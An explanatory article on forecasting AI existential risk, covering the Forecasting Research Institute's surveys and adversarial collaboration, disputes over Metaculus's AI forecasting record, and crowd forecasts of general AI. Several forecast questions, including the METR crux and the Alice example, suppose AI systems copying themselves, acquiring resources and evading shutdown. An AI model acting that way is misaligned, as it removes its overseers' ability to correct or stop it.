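The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, commissioned two anonymous reviews of the report, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). After the journal version appeared, The Unjournal used the AI model Claude 4.5 to compare it with the reviewers' suggestions. Some changes seemed to reflect their comments, but the journal version did not adopt several major suggestions, such as adding more statistical measures and inference. The Unjournal acknowledged that the reviewers or Claude might be mistaken and invited a response.

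Readers could easily misinterpret the statistics that FRI did provide. One reader was surprised by how narrow the 95% confidence intervals for total extinction risk were, with the superforecasters' upper bound only twice the lower. Another explained that the interval was for the group's median forecast. It therefore shows how precisely FRI measured the superforecasters' views, but doesn't show how accurate those views are.

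In a survey of the public, estimates of the risk of extinction from AI depended heavily on the format of the question. FRI asked several hundred people, mostly college graduates from Britain and the United States, about the same risks. Their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' median and the experts'. FRI then asked them again for odds, and showed them eight or ten events with known low probabilities, such as being killed by lightning. The median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

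Karger attributes the drop from 2% to one in 30 million to the examples, though readers often attribute it to asking for odds instead of percentages. FRI had changed both at once. In a follow-up, FRI removed the least likely examples, and several people picked the lowest number still on the list. They may have had no particular probability in mind and only meant that the risk was very small. In that case, neither figure is much evidence of what the public believes.

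Examples can also improve a forecast. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the chance of dying from lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of around one in 50,000. But there are no records for extinction from AI like those for deaths from stings.

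An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller among the tournament's participants, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If the superforecasters' estimates fell by a factor of a thousand, the effect would be much weaker than in the public survey but would still transform the result. It is somewhat reassuring that the superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million, which shows they could use very small numbers when they wanted to. When Karger gave the interview in 2024, FRI had not yet repeated the test with superforecasters or experts.

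## Metaculus's record on AI questions (Mühlbacher and Scoblic, 2023)

Nobody can yet score the XPT's forecasts for 2100, but Metaculus had been asking shorter-range questions about AI for years, and 152 of them had resolved by May 2023. People who studied this record disagreed about whether the crowd's forecasts were much better than chance.

### The claim that the forecasts were "near chance"

Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, reviewed Metaculus's record in July 2021, when he could find 64 usable AI questions that had resolved. He used the Community Prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life, so that the crowd got no credit for answers that later became obvious. On 41 yes-or-no questions, the crowd's probabilities implied that about 17 developments would happen, and 11 did. A result that low would occur only 2.5% of the time if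 the probabilities were right and the questions were independent, but the questions may not have been independent, because one slow year for AI can affect many of them.

On 16 questions about quantities, the crowd overestimated progress on eight and underestimated it on the other eight. Only two results fell inside its middle 50% range, where about eight should have, so the crowd was much too confident. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (2023) later described Dillon's review as weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected AI to advance too fast.

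In March 2023, Vasco Grilo's *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* used scores from Metaculus's public track-record page. Averaged over the time that questions were open, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.126 across all subjects but 0.237 in the "artificial intelligence" category, which had 46 resolved yes-or-no questions. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25, so Grilo described the forecasts in this category as "close to random". He also warned that Metaculus kept other AI questions in other categories, and that its more elaborate aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, scored a much better 0.168 in this one.

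In a comment, Grilo broke the scores down by how long before resolution the crowd had made its forecast:

| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community Prediction, AI | Metaculus Prediction, AI | Community Prediction, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 0.092 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 0.145 |

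A year ahead, the Community Prediction on AI questions scored slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%. This is the best evidence for the claim of randomness, but it comes from only 13 questions. The rows also cover different sets of questions, because only questions that stayed open for at least a year have a year-ahead forecast. The Metaculus Prediction apparently became more accurate at longer range, which is hard to explain except by this difference in questions.

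*Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023), posted the same day as Grilo's post, drew attention to the site's latest dates for general AI. A commenter, Guy Raveh, objected that these forecasts weren't "more reliable than chance". When asked what he meant, he said they gave no more information than a coin flip about whether general AI would come in one period or another. Grilo's scores could not settle this because they came from resolved questions, and the questions about general AI were still open.

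In May, Metaculus replied to a recent claim that its forecasts were "near chance", without saying who had made it. The score it disputed, 0.237, was Grilo's, and Open Philanthropy described the reply as a response to his post.

By then Grilo had published a more favourable analysis. Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, covered all the AI categories, with 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, and compared the crowd with Laplace's rule of succession. This rule looks only at earlier questions in the same categories and forecasts

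(1 + number resolved to yes) / (2 + number resolved).

For instance, if 5 of 14 earlier questions had resolved to yes, the next forecast would be 6/16, or 37.5%. The rule scored 0.248, compared with 0.210 for the Community Prediction and 0.160 for the Metaculus Prediction. A second version, which moved steadily from the first forecast towards 0% or 100% as the closing date approached, scored 0.285, worse than always forecasting 50%.

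Scott Alexander, in *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023), concluded that AI was harder to forecast than most subjects but far from impossible. He compared the rule's score of 0.248 with the Metaculus Prediction's 0.160. The Community Prediction's advantage over the rule was less than half the Metaculus Prediction's. The rule beat the Community Prediction in two categories of seven questions each.

### The 152 questions

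Metaculus published its reply, *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, on 30 May 2023. The version on Metaculus's site lists Peter Mühlbacher, a research scientist, and Peter Scoblic, the director of nuclear risk, as authors. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum also lists Will Aldred, an AI forecasting analyst.

Mühlbacher and Scoblic included every resolved question that belonged to at least one of four AI categories. The 64 yes-or-no questions had 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 users. The 88 continuous questions, which were about quantities or dates, had 13,683 forecasts by 1,114 users. They averaged each aggregate's score over the time a question was open. For the continuous questions they used the CRPS, on which lower is also better.

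| | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| Reduction from baseline | 17% | 27% | |
| CRPS, 88 continuous questions | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |
| Reduction from baseline | 44% | 40% | |

The baselines are a constant 50% and an even spread of probability over the question's range. Relative to the Community Prediction's score of 0.207, always saying 50% is 21% worse and picking probabilities at random is 61% worse. Mühlbacher and Scoblic give 19% and 57%, apparently because they divided by the rounded score, 0.21.

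Mühlbacher and Scoblic concluded that forecasters did better on continuous questions than on yes-or-no questions. Comparing the scores, 0.096 for continuous questions and 0.207 for yes-or-no questions, exaggerates the difference because the baseline is also lower for continuous questions. But the crowd also improved on the baseline by more on continuous questions. When they resampled the 88 questions to see how much luck could matter, the crowd did as badly as the baseline in less than 0.1% of the samples.

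The crowd therefore knew something, but a CRPS of 0.096 does not require precise knowledge. If outcomes were spread evenly over the range, a forecaster who knew only which half would contain the outcome, and spread probability evenly over that half, would average 0.083, slightly better than the crowd. When the range is wide, common sense may be enough to pick the right half.

### How well a calibrated crowd would score

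The main argument in the reply was that 0.207 is a respectable score on hard questions. Even a forecaster who states an event's true probability, *p*, has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), because the event itself is uncertain. This gives the following scores for a perfectly calibrated forecaster:

| Probability of the event | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 |
| 40% or 60% | 0.240 |
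| 30% or 70% | 0.210 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.160 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.090 |

Setting *p*(1 − *p*) equal to 0.207 gives *p* ≈ 29% or 71%. A calibrated forecaster who faced only questions with probabilities between those two would score worse than the Community Prediction did. To average 0.207, the forecaster needs a fair number of questions on which a confident answer is justified. The average would be 0.205, for example, if half the questions had a probability of 50% and the other half 20%.

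Grilo had made the score sound much less useful by noting that a forecaster would get a Brier score of 0.210 by giving 54.2% to every event that happened and 45.8% to every event that did not. He doubted that replacing 50% with either number would change many decisions. But no real forecaster leans the right way on every question while staying that close to 50%. A forecaster can earn almost the same score by giving 71% to whichever answer looks more likely and being right 71% of the time, and a 71% forecast could change a decision.

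Mühlbacher and Scoblic also simulated the scores a calibrated crowd would get. They treated the average Community Prediction on each of the 64 questions as the event's true probability, then repeatedly drew a random outcome for each question and calculated the crowd's score. Nearly a quarter of the simulated scores were worse than the actual score of 0.207, so that score would not be unusual for a calibrated crowd.

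Mühlbacher and Scoblic argued that if the data cannot rule out perfect calibration, nobody can conclude that the crowd is near chance. This does not follow, because if half of all events happen, a crowd that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated and exactly at chance.

The simulation can also miss poor calibration. If a crowd gives every event a 29% chance and only 15% of them happen, its expected score is 0.147, much better than the 0.206 it would expect if 29% were correct. A test that looks for unusually bad scores would not catch this error. Dillon's sample had a milder version of it. The crowd expected about 17 events and 11 happened, yet it scored 0.2027, almost exactly the 0.2032 that a calibrated crowd would expect.

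Mühlbacher and Scoblic checked calibration more directly by comparing the Community Prediction with how often events happened at each level of probability. About half of their 50% confidence intervals included perfect calibration, as expected for a calibrated crowd. However, they had only 64 questions across ten probability bands, or about six per band. If a crowd correctly gives each of six independent events a 30% chance, there is a 63% chance that one or two will happen. If the true chance of each event is 20%, the chance that one or two will happen is 64%, so six questions are too few to distinguish the two cases. Mühlbacher and Scoblic wrote that they were not claiming perfect calibration.

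Comparing the score directly with 0.25 is a better answer to the charge that the forecasts were near chance. If all 64 forecasts had been 29% or 71%, the standard error of the average score would be about 0.024, which puts 0.207 about 1.8 standard errors below 0.25. That is fairly good evidence that the Community Prediction had some skill on yes-or-no questions, but it is too weak to support Metaculus's view that getting such a score by chance is "untenable". The evidence is weaker if the questions' outcomes were correlated.

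### Hard questions or an ignorant crowd

The argument from *p*(1 − *p*) depends on the uncertainty being inherent in the question, but much of it may come from what the forecasters didn't know. One commenter pointed out that even a coin toss is certain to someone who knows enough about the throw. Another replied that "true probability" was a somewhat silly term, but that any replacement would have to specify which information forecasters could reasonably have obtained, which is difficult for AI questions. A crowd that says 50% gets the same score whether nobody could have known more or the crowd did not look up the answer.

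The Metaculus Prediction scored 12% lower than a plain median of the same users' forecasts on the same 64 questions. This suggests that the forecasts contained information the median lost, and that some of the uncertainty was avoidable.

AI scores were also clearly worse than scores on other subjects. Across 1,735 resolved yes-or-no questions, Grilo reported 0.127 for the Community Prediction and 0.122 for the Metaculus Prediction. His corresponding scores for AI questions were 0.210 and 0.160, which are 65% and 31% higher. A difference in how often questions resolved to yes cannot explain this, since Laplace's rule did about equally well on AI questions (0.248) and on all questions (0.247). Mühlbacher and Scoblic suspected that AI questions were harder. The crowd may also have known less about AI than about elections.

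In the "artificial intelligence" category, Grilo found that questions with more forecasts had somewhat worse scores, but the correlation (0.32 across 33 questions) was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). He wondered whether popular questions attract worse forecasters. Surprising news could also explain the pattern, since it could prompt people to revise their forecasts and make their earlier ones score worse.

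### Tougher baselines

A forecaster who always says 50% ignores the fact that most forecasting questions resolve to no. In Grilo's "artificial intelligence" category, which started the dispute, 36.5% of the yes-or-no questions resolved to yes. Always saying 36.5% would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the Community Prediction's 0.237, but nobody could have known the exact percentage in advance. Laplace's rule, which a forecaster could have used because it estimates the percentage from earlier questions, scored 0.271, worse than both the Community Prediction and always saying 50%.

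Metaculus did better than either figure on the wider set of 64 questions. But for many AI questions, the natural comparison is a trend line. If a question asks how many machine learning papers will come out by June, or how high the best score on a benchmark will be, a forecaster can extend last year's growth. Metaculus instead compared its crowd with a forecast spread evenly over the whole range, which is much easier to beat, so the result doesn't show whether the crowd is more accurate than a simple extrapolation.

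The questions covered AI capabilities, but also funding for AI companies, their strategies, new laws, export bans, hardware and the popularity of research fields. Someone could earn a good average score by understanding legislatures and stock prices without knowing how fast AI would improve. Mühlbacher and Scoblic acknowledged that a good record across all the questions does not guarantee accuracy on any particular one. Their example of a meaningful continuous question, when the first general AI will be announced, did not have an answer yet.

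Open-ended date questions create a further bias. If forecasters expect an event in 2040, the question can have resolved by 2023 only if the event happened early. Dillon had found that six of the seven resolved date questions in his sample resolved earlier than the crowd expected. He did not treat this as evidence of pessimism, because the questions that would show the opposite error were still open.

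Metaculus was also evaluating its own forecasts, as one commenter noted when asking for the data. The response pointed to the site's public data interface and offered the code, which was untidy and part of a larger project. Grilo had no such conflict of interest. His 0.210 for the Community Prediction is close to Metaculus's 0.207, but he copied it from Metaculus's track-record page. The two sources differ more on the Metaculus Prediction. Grilo gives 0.160 as its average over each question's life, and 0.182, the figure in Metaculus's reply, as its score a tenth of the way through. If 0.160 is the right average, Metaculus made its better aggregate look less accurate than it was.

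No group of AI experts answered the same 152 questions, so these scores cannot show whether the crowd was better or worse than specialists. *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* gives an example of a fair comparison between two groups, Nikos Bosse's analysis of questions that appeared on both Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus had the better score on 48 of 64 questions and averaged 0.084, compared with Manifold's 0.107. Nobody had made a similar comparison between Metaculus users and AI researchers.

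### Why the elaborate aggregate lost on quantities

On yes-or-no questions about AI, the Metaculus Prediction's weighting and extremising improved the score from 0.207 to 0.182. On continuous questions, they made the CRPS 7% worse, from 0.096 to 0.103. The Metaculus Prediction's log score on continuous questions, where higher is better, was also worse, at 0.842 compared with 0.969 for the Community Prediction.

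The explanation given in the comments under Metaculus's post was overconfidence. On the continuous AI questions with the worst scores, the Community Prediction had already put too little probability on the range where the answer fell, and extremising made this worse. Extremising pushes the probabilities away from 50% at every cut-off, which narrows the forecast curve. That helps if the crowd's curve is too wide, but Dillon's 16 questions had already suggested that it was too narrow.

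A numerical example shows why the two scores react so differently. Take a question with a range from 0 to 1, a bell-shaped forecast centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a result of 0.8. Now narrow the forecast to a standard deviation of 0.07:

| Standard deviation | CRPS (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.244 | −3.1 |
| 0.07 | 0.261 | −7.4 |

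The forecast was already bad, so the CRPS, which cannot exceed 1, rises by only 7%. The log score gets much worse because the narrower curve gives almost no probability to values near 0.8. If the result had been 0.55, narrowing the curve would have improved the CRPS slightly, from 0.033 to 0.030. An aggregate can gain slightly on most questions in this way and still lose overall because of a few large surprises.

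These results make it hard to recommend one formula for combining AI forecasts. Extremising seems to have suited the yes-or-no questions, where the median of many cautious forecasts is too close to 50%. It did not suit questions such as how many supercomputers would pass a speed test, where forecasters had underestimated the uncertainty.

### The tournament that Open Philanthropy paid for

The crowd's errors are clearer in a narrower set of questions. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to forecast AI progress, with prize money for accuracy. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, using the Metaculus Prediction at the time each question closed to new forecasts.

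The forecasts showed no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, but they erred in opposite directions on different subjects. The crowd underestimated scores on AI benchmarks, as Hypermind's forecasters had on MATH and MMLU. It overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. It may also have overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, though that error could be due to chance. An average over all AI questions, like the one in Metaculus's May analysis, can hide these errors.

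One reading is that AI improves surprisingly fast on tests while its effects elsewhere lag behind, but Prieto had doubts about this. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. Paper counts over six months may depend on conference deadlines. The biggest errors on computing came from a jump in the price of graphics chips, which he attributed to shortages after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Nothing similar explained the errors on benchmarks, and he did not think they were near misses caused by a paper published just before the deadline.

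Accuracy did not vary with the number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100 per question, or with the time between a question's closing and its resolution. The first finding fits earlier research in which the benefit of adding forecasters levels off well before 100.

Prieto concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance". The average log score was 0.701 bits relative to an even spread of probability, which means the crowd typically gave the true answer about 1.6 times as much probability as an even spread would. The average for all continuous questions on Metaculus was 2.17 bits, or about 4.5 times as much. Around 70% of the tournament forecasts beat the even spread.

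Mühlbacher objected to this last figure as a measure of skill. A perfect forecast of the sum of two fair dice gives totals such as 2 and 12 less probability than an even spread over the 11 possible totals does, so it beats the even spread on only two-thirds of rolls, less than the crowd's 70%. Prieto replied that the comparison should use the best simple forecast available, and that he had assumed no simple forecast was better than an even spread for these questions. But many of them had past data, so a trend line would again have been a harder benchmark.

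Mühlbacher also objected that many tournament questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus. Comparing scores at closing time therefore meant comparing long-range forecasts about AI with much shorter-range forecasts about other topics. Prieto accepted this as an important caveat. The caveat weakens the evidence that AI is unusually hard to forecast, but does not affect the finding about benchmarks.

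An earlier series, from late 2019 and early 2020, invited both top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts. They averaged 1.766 bits on 11 continuous questions, much better than the 0.701 of the later tournament, and showed no bias. The questions were different and the experts and forecasters made up a single crowd, so it's unclear whether the score was higher because the experts helped or because the questions were easier.

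When asked how likely the error on benchmarks was to recur, Prieto said he was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated progress so far, but he expected forecasters to have learned from it. Mühlbacher then opened a Metaculus question on where future benchmark results would fall, on average, within the Community Prediction's distribution. An answer of 0.5 would mean no bias, and a higher answer would mean the crowd was still underestimating progress.

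### Figures from 2026

Recent scores for Metaculus as a whole look much better than 0.207, but they don't necessarily mean that the crowd has improved or that it now forecasts AI well. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a comparison of the crowd with three language models, gives the Community Prediction a Brier score of 0.084 on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions and 0.100 on a subset of 414. In 2023 the Community Prediction already scored 0.092 across all subjects at resolution, compared with 0.126 averaged over each question's life, so timing alone can change the score by more than a quarter. Metaculus's May 2026 review, *AI forecasting in 2026*, compares people with automated forecasters and gives no separate score for AI questions.

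## Attempts to explain why forecasters and AI specialists disagree, 2023 to 2024

The XPT's AI specialists thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as its superforecasters did. Neither Metaculus's scores nor the XPT's own short-range questions explained this difference. Avital Morris wrote in a post with FRI that the two groups had often given the same answers to the short-range questions. If worried and unworried people expect the same events by 2030, those events will not show who is right about 2100.

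FRI therefore asked people on both sides to look for better questions together in April and May 2023. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the two sides finished almost as far apart as they had started.

### Two groups chosen because they disagreed

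FRI recruited 11 "sceptics" from XPT participants who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the probability above 10%. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

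The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that for at least a million years kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. Participants argued in an online forum and held a video call with an opponent every two weeks, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

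The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, rather than because of the sceptics' arguments.

### What a crux is worth

In this project, a crux was a question whose answer would change someone's forecast of catastrophe. The participants and FRI came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and wrote four more for forecasts that took about an hour. All but one would resolve by 2030.

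Rosenberg and colleagues explain the value of a crux with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if it does, she will raise her forecast to 28%. Her forecast if it does not, *r*, then follows, because her present forecast has to be the weighted average of the two:

20% = 35% × 28% + 65% × *r*, so *r* = 15.7%.

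| Answer | Probability | Alice's new forecast | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 35% | 28% | +8.0 |
| No | 65% | 15.7% | −4.3 |

The two changes, weighted by their probabilities, must cancel out, because if Alice expected to become more worried on average, she should already be more worried. During the project, one sceptic told an opponent that there was perhaps a 50% chance of changing their own forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic then realised that the forecast must be too low and raised it tenfold.

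The value of a crux therefore has to depend on the size of the changes and not their direction. Alice's forecast will move by 5.6 points on average. FRI instead used the expected improvement in her log score. For a move from *p* to *q*, this is

*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

With base-10 logarithms, a "yes" answer to the crux is worth 0.0080 to Alice and a "no" answer is worth 0.0027, so the crux is worth a weighted average of 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217. The crux is worth 2.1% of that maximum, about as much as the best 2030 questions were worth to the concerned group.

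A very low forecast limits how valuable any crux can be. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. This partly explains why the sceptics' expected changes were small.

### The best cruxes

These are the median forecasts on some of the questions. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. METR (then called ARC Evals) is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

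| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| The XPT superforecasters' median for AI risk reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
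| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned side agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.10% |

Each group's most valuable question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, this was a question about alignment researchers' views, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered it would not have changed their own views at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants assumed that if people they trusted had changed their minds, convincing new evidence must have turned up. They doubt that the participants were simply deferring to those people.

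Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the question about war may have mattered because a war could start a rush to build more powerful AI. Some popular debate topics were worth nothing to the median person in either group, including faster US growth and a legal requirement to test AI systems before release.

To find out which question would bring the sides together, FRI compared all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The METR question came first for 49 pairs. Its typical effect was on a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant called Yael:

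| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it does not | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. FRI combined these into 22.2% using the geometric mean of odds. The expected gap is then 22.2% × 30.3 + 77.8% × 19.2, or 21.7 points, about one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48 points, apparently because they applied the 5.35% reduction they had found on their logarithmic scale to the gap in percentage points.

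Even this small narrowing depends on the compromise probability. With Yael's own 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, since nobody can expect their own forecast to move on average. The gap will narrow mainly if the dangerous abilities fail to appear and Yael becomes less worried, and it will grow if they do appear.

Rosenberg and colleagues valued each crux separately, so several surprises together might change people's forecasts much more. The forecasts were also unstable. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour, so the event went from raising their estimate of the risk to lowering it.

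### A crux about famous mathematical problems

One of the ten-minute questions was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or one of the unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems. The concerned group's median forecast was 10% and the sceptics' was 20%. Under the rules, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers decides whether prompts to an AI system produced the key pieces of the solution.

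If the question resolves yes, the sceptics' median forecast has the better Brier score, 0.64 compared with the concerned group's 0.81. But neither group had expected the answer to change the risk of catastrophe much. The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it did not, while the concerned group's medians were 20% and about 24%.

People may not react as they predicted, though. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but three lowered their forecasts within two months because of policymakers' interest.

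### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in typical human well-being below 4 on a scale of 10.

| When the bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
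| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Karger interprets the groups' disagreement as largely about timing, but most of the convergence comes from the wider definition of the outcome rather than the longer horizon. The concerned group's final forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times as high.

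Both groups expected AI to surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Sceptics expected that many important tasks would still need people and that robots would develop more slowly than software.

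A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found the question about AI replacing humans hard to interpret, because it might include a future in which people follow the advice of AI systems that serve their interests. The reader also thought extinction was about one-fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, and that the focus on extinction could mislead people.

### Questions drawn from expert interviews

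FRI also tested whether interviews with experts could produce more informative questions than the ones already on forecasting platforms. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe interviews of about an hour with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interview went roughly like this:

1. The interviewee gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100.
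2. They thought of events by an early date, such as 2030, that were at least 10% likely and would change this probability substantially.
3. They chose one and gave a new probability, supposing that it had happened.
4. They did the same for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070, usually following one path of increasingly serious warning signs.

FRI promised $1,000 to interviewees whose ideas led to the most valuable questions. Its staff then wrote 75 questions with exact resolution rules. One would resolve yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country had kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or had done one of several similar things. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecast of extinction. FRI then ranked the questions by the measure of value from the adversarial collaboration.

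For comparison, FRI took ten AI questions from two forecasting platforms, chosen mainly for their large numbers of forecasters. These were the top three from each source:

| Question | Source | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many citizens of assets or rights | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
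| Success in aligning superhuman AI | Platforms | 0.28% |
| A long-running bet on the Turing test | Platforms | 0.27% |
| Brain emulation | Platforms | 0.23% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were more informative than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

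This is fair evidence that popular questions reveal little about extinction risk, but people on forecasting platforms don't choose questions for that purpose. Questions written to be informative, but without any interviews, would have been a harder test. The top question is also weak as an early warning, since it resolves to yes only after AI has killed a large number of people.

In August 2024, FRI put four of the most informative questions on Metaculus. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) pairs each with the question about extinction, so a larger crowd can forecast how the answers would change the risk.

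### Explanations of the gap

Some readers of the XPT had suspected that the two sides didn't understand each other. In the adversarial collaboration, both sides could list their opponents' best arguments accurately and still disagreed. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against the suspicion in their summary and "strong evidence" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because a person can repeat an argument without seriously considering that it might be true. Karger thinks the study is evidence against misunderstanding and different short-term expectations as explanations, and for different long-term expectations and deeper differences in worldview.

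One such difference concerns assumptions about unprecedented events. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents. Teshi, a concerned participant, described how this affects risk estimates. Sceptics list what must go wrong for humanity to die out, and if four independent steps each have a 30% chance of happening, the risk is 0.8%. Concerned people list what must go right, and if three steps each have a 70% chance of going right, the risk is 66%. Both calculations leave out other routes to the same result. *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests filling in one's own probabilities for another person's list of steps, which could show whether two people disagree about the numbers or the list. FRI's cruxes did not test these starting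 assumptions directly.

The cruxes are more informative about how far people trust long theoretical arguments. An agreed theoretical solution to alignment would have cut the concerned group's median forecast from 25% to 2% and left the sceptics' unchanged, while a practical demonstration of dangerous abilities would have raised the sceptics' tenfold. However, the concerned group was to choose the experts who would judge the theoretical solution, so the sceptics may have distrusted those experts more than the theory.

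Sceptics also said that people would notice the danger and respond. They gave a 20% chance that humanity would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%. Their forecasts of regulation fit this explanation less well. In ten-minute forecasts, they gave a 15% chance that the United States would adopt at least four of 12 proposed AI policies by 2030, while the concerned group gave 65%. In the longer exercise, FRI raised the threshold to five policies, which should have lowered both groups' forecasts. The sceptics' median instead rose to 50%, while the concerned group's fell to 36%, which suggests that neither group had a settled view of what governments would do.

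The choice of participants explains part of the gap. FRI picked people because they disagreed, so the difference between 20% and 0.12% is weak evidence about specialists and forecasters in general. People with firm, well-argued opinions may also be unusually hard to persuade. And because nearly all the worried participants were specialists and most of the unworried ones were superforecasters, the study cannot separate the effects of forecasting skill from those of training or social circle. Sceptical specialists would help separate them, but they were hard to recruit. McCaslin and colleagues wanted to interview experts with low estimates of the risk, yet 13 of their 21 experts put extinction from AI above 10%, and only one put it below 1%.

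## Crowd forecasts of when general AI will arrive

Metaculus has asked since 2020 when a general AI system will first exist. The question has two versions, and in the second half of 2026 the median forecasts were September 2027 for a "weakly general" system and November 2030 for a general one. Other groups have given dates decades later, though often for a different event.

### What the Metaculus questions require

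In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the Metaculus user Anthony asked when someone would publicly announce a single AI system that could do four tasks. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) followed seven months later with a harder list of tasks.

| Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio files |
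| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common sense through ambiguous pronouns | Score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU and 90% on average |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt |
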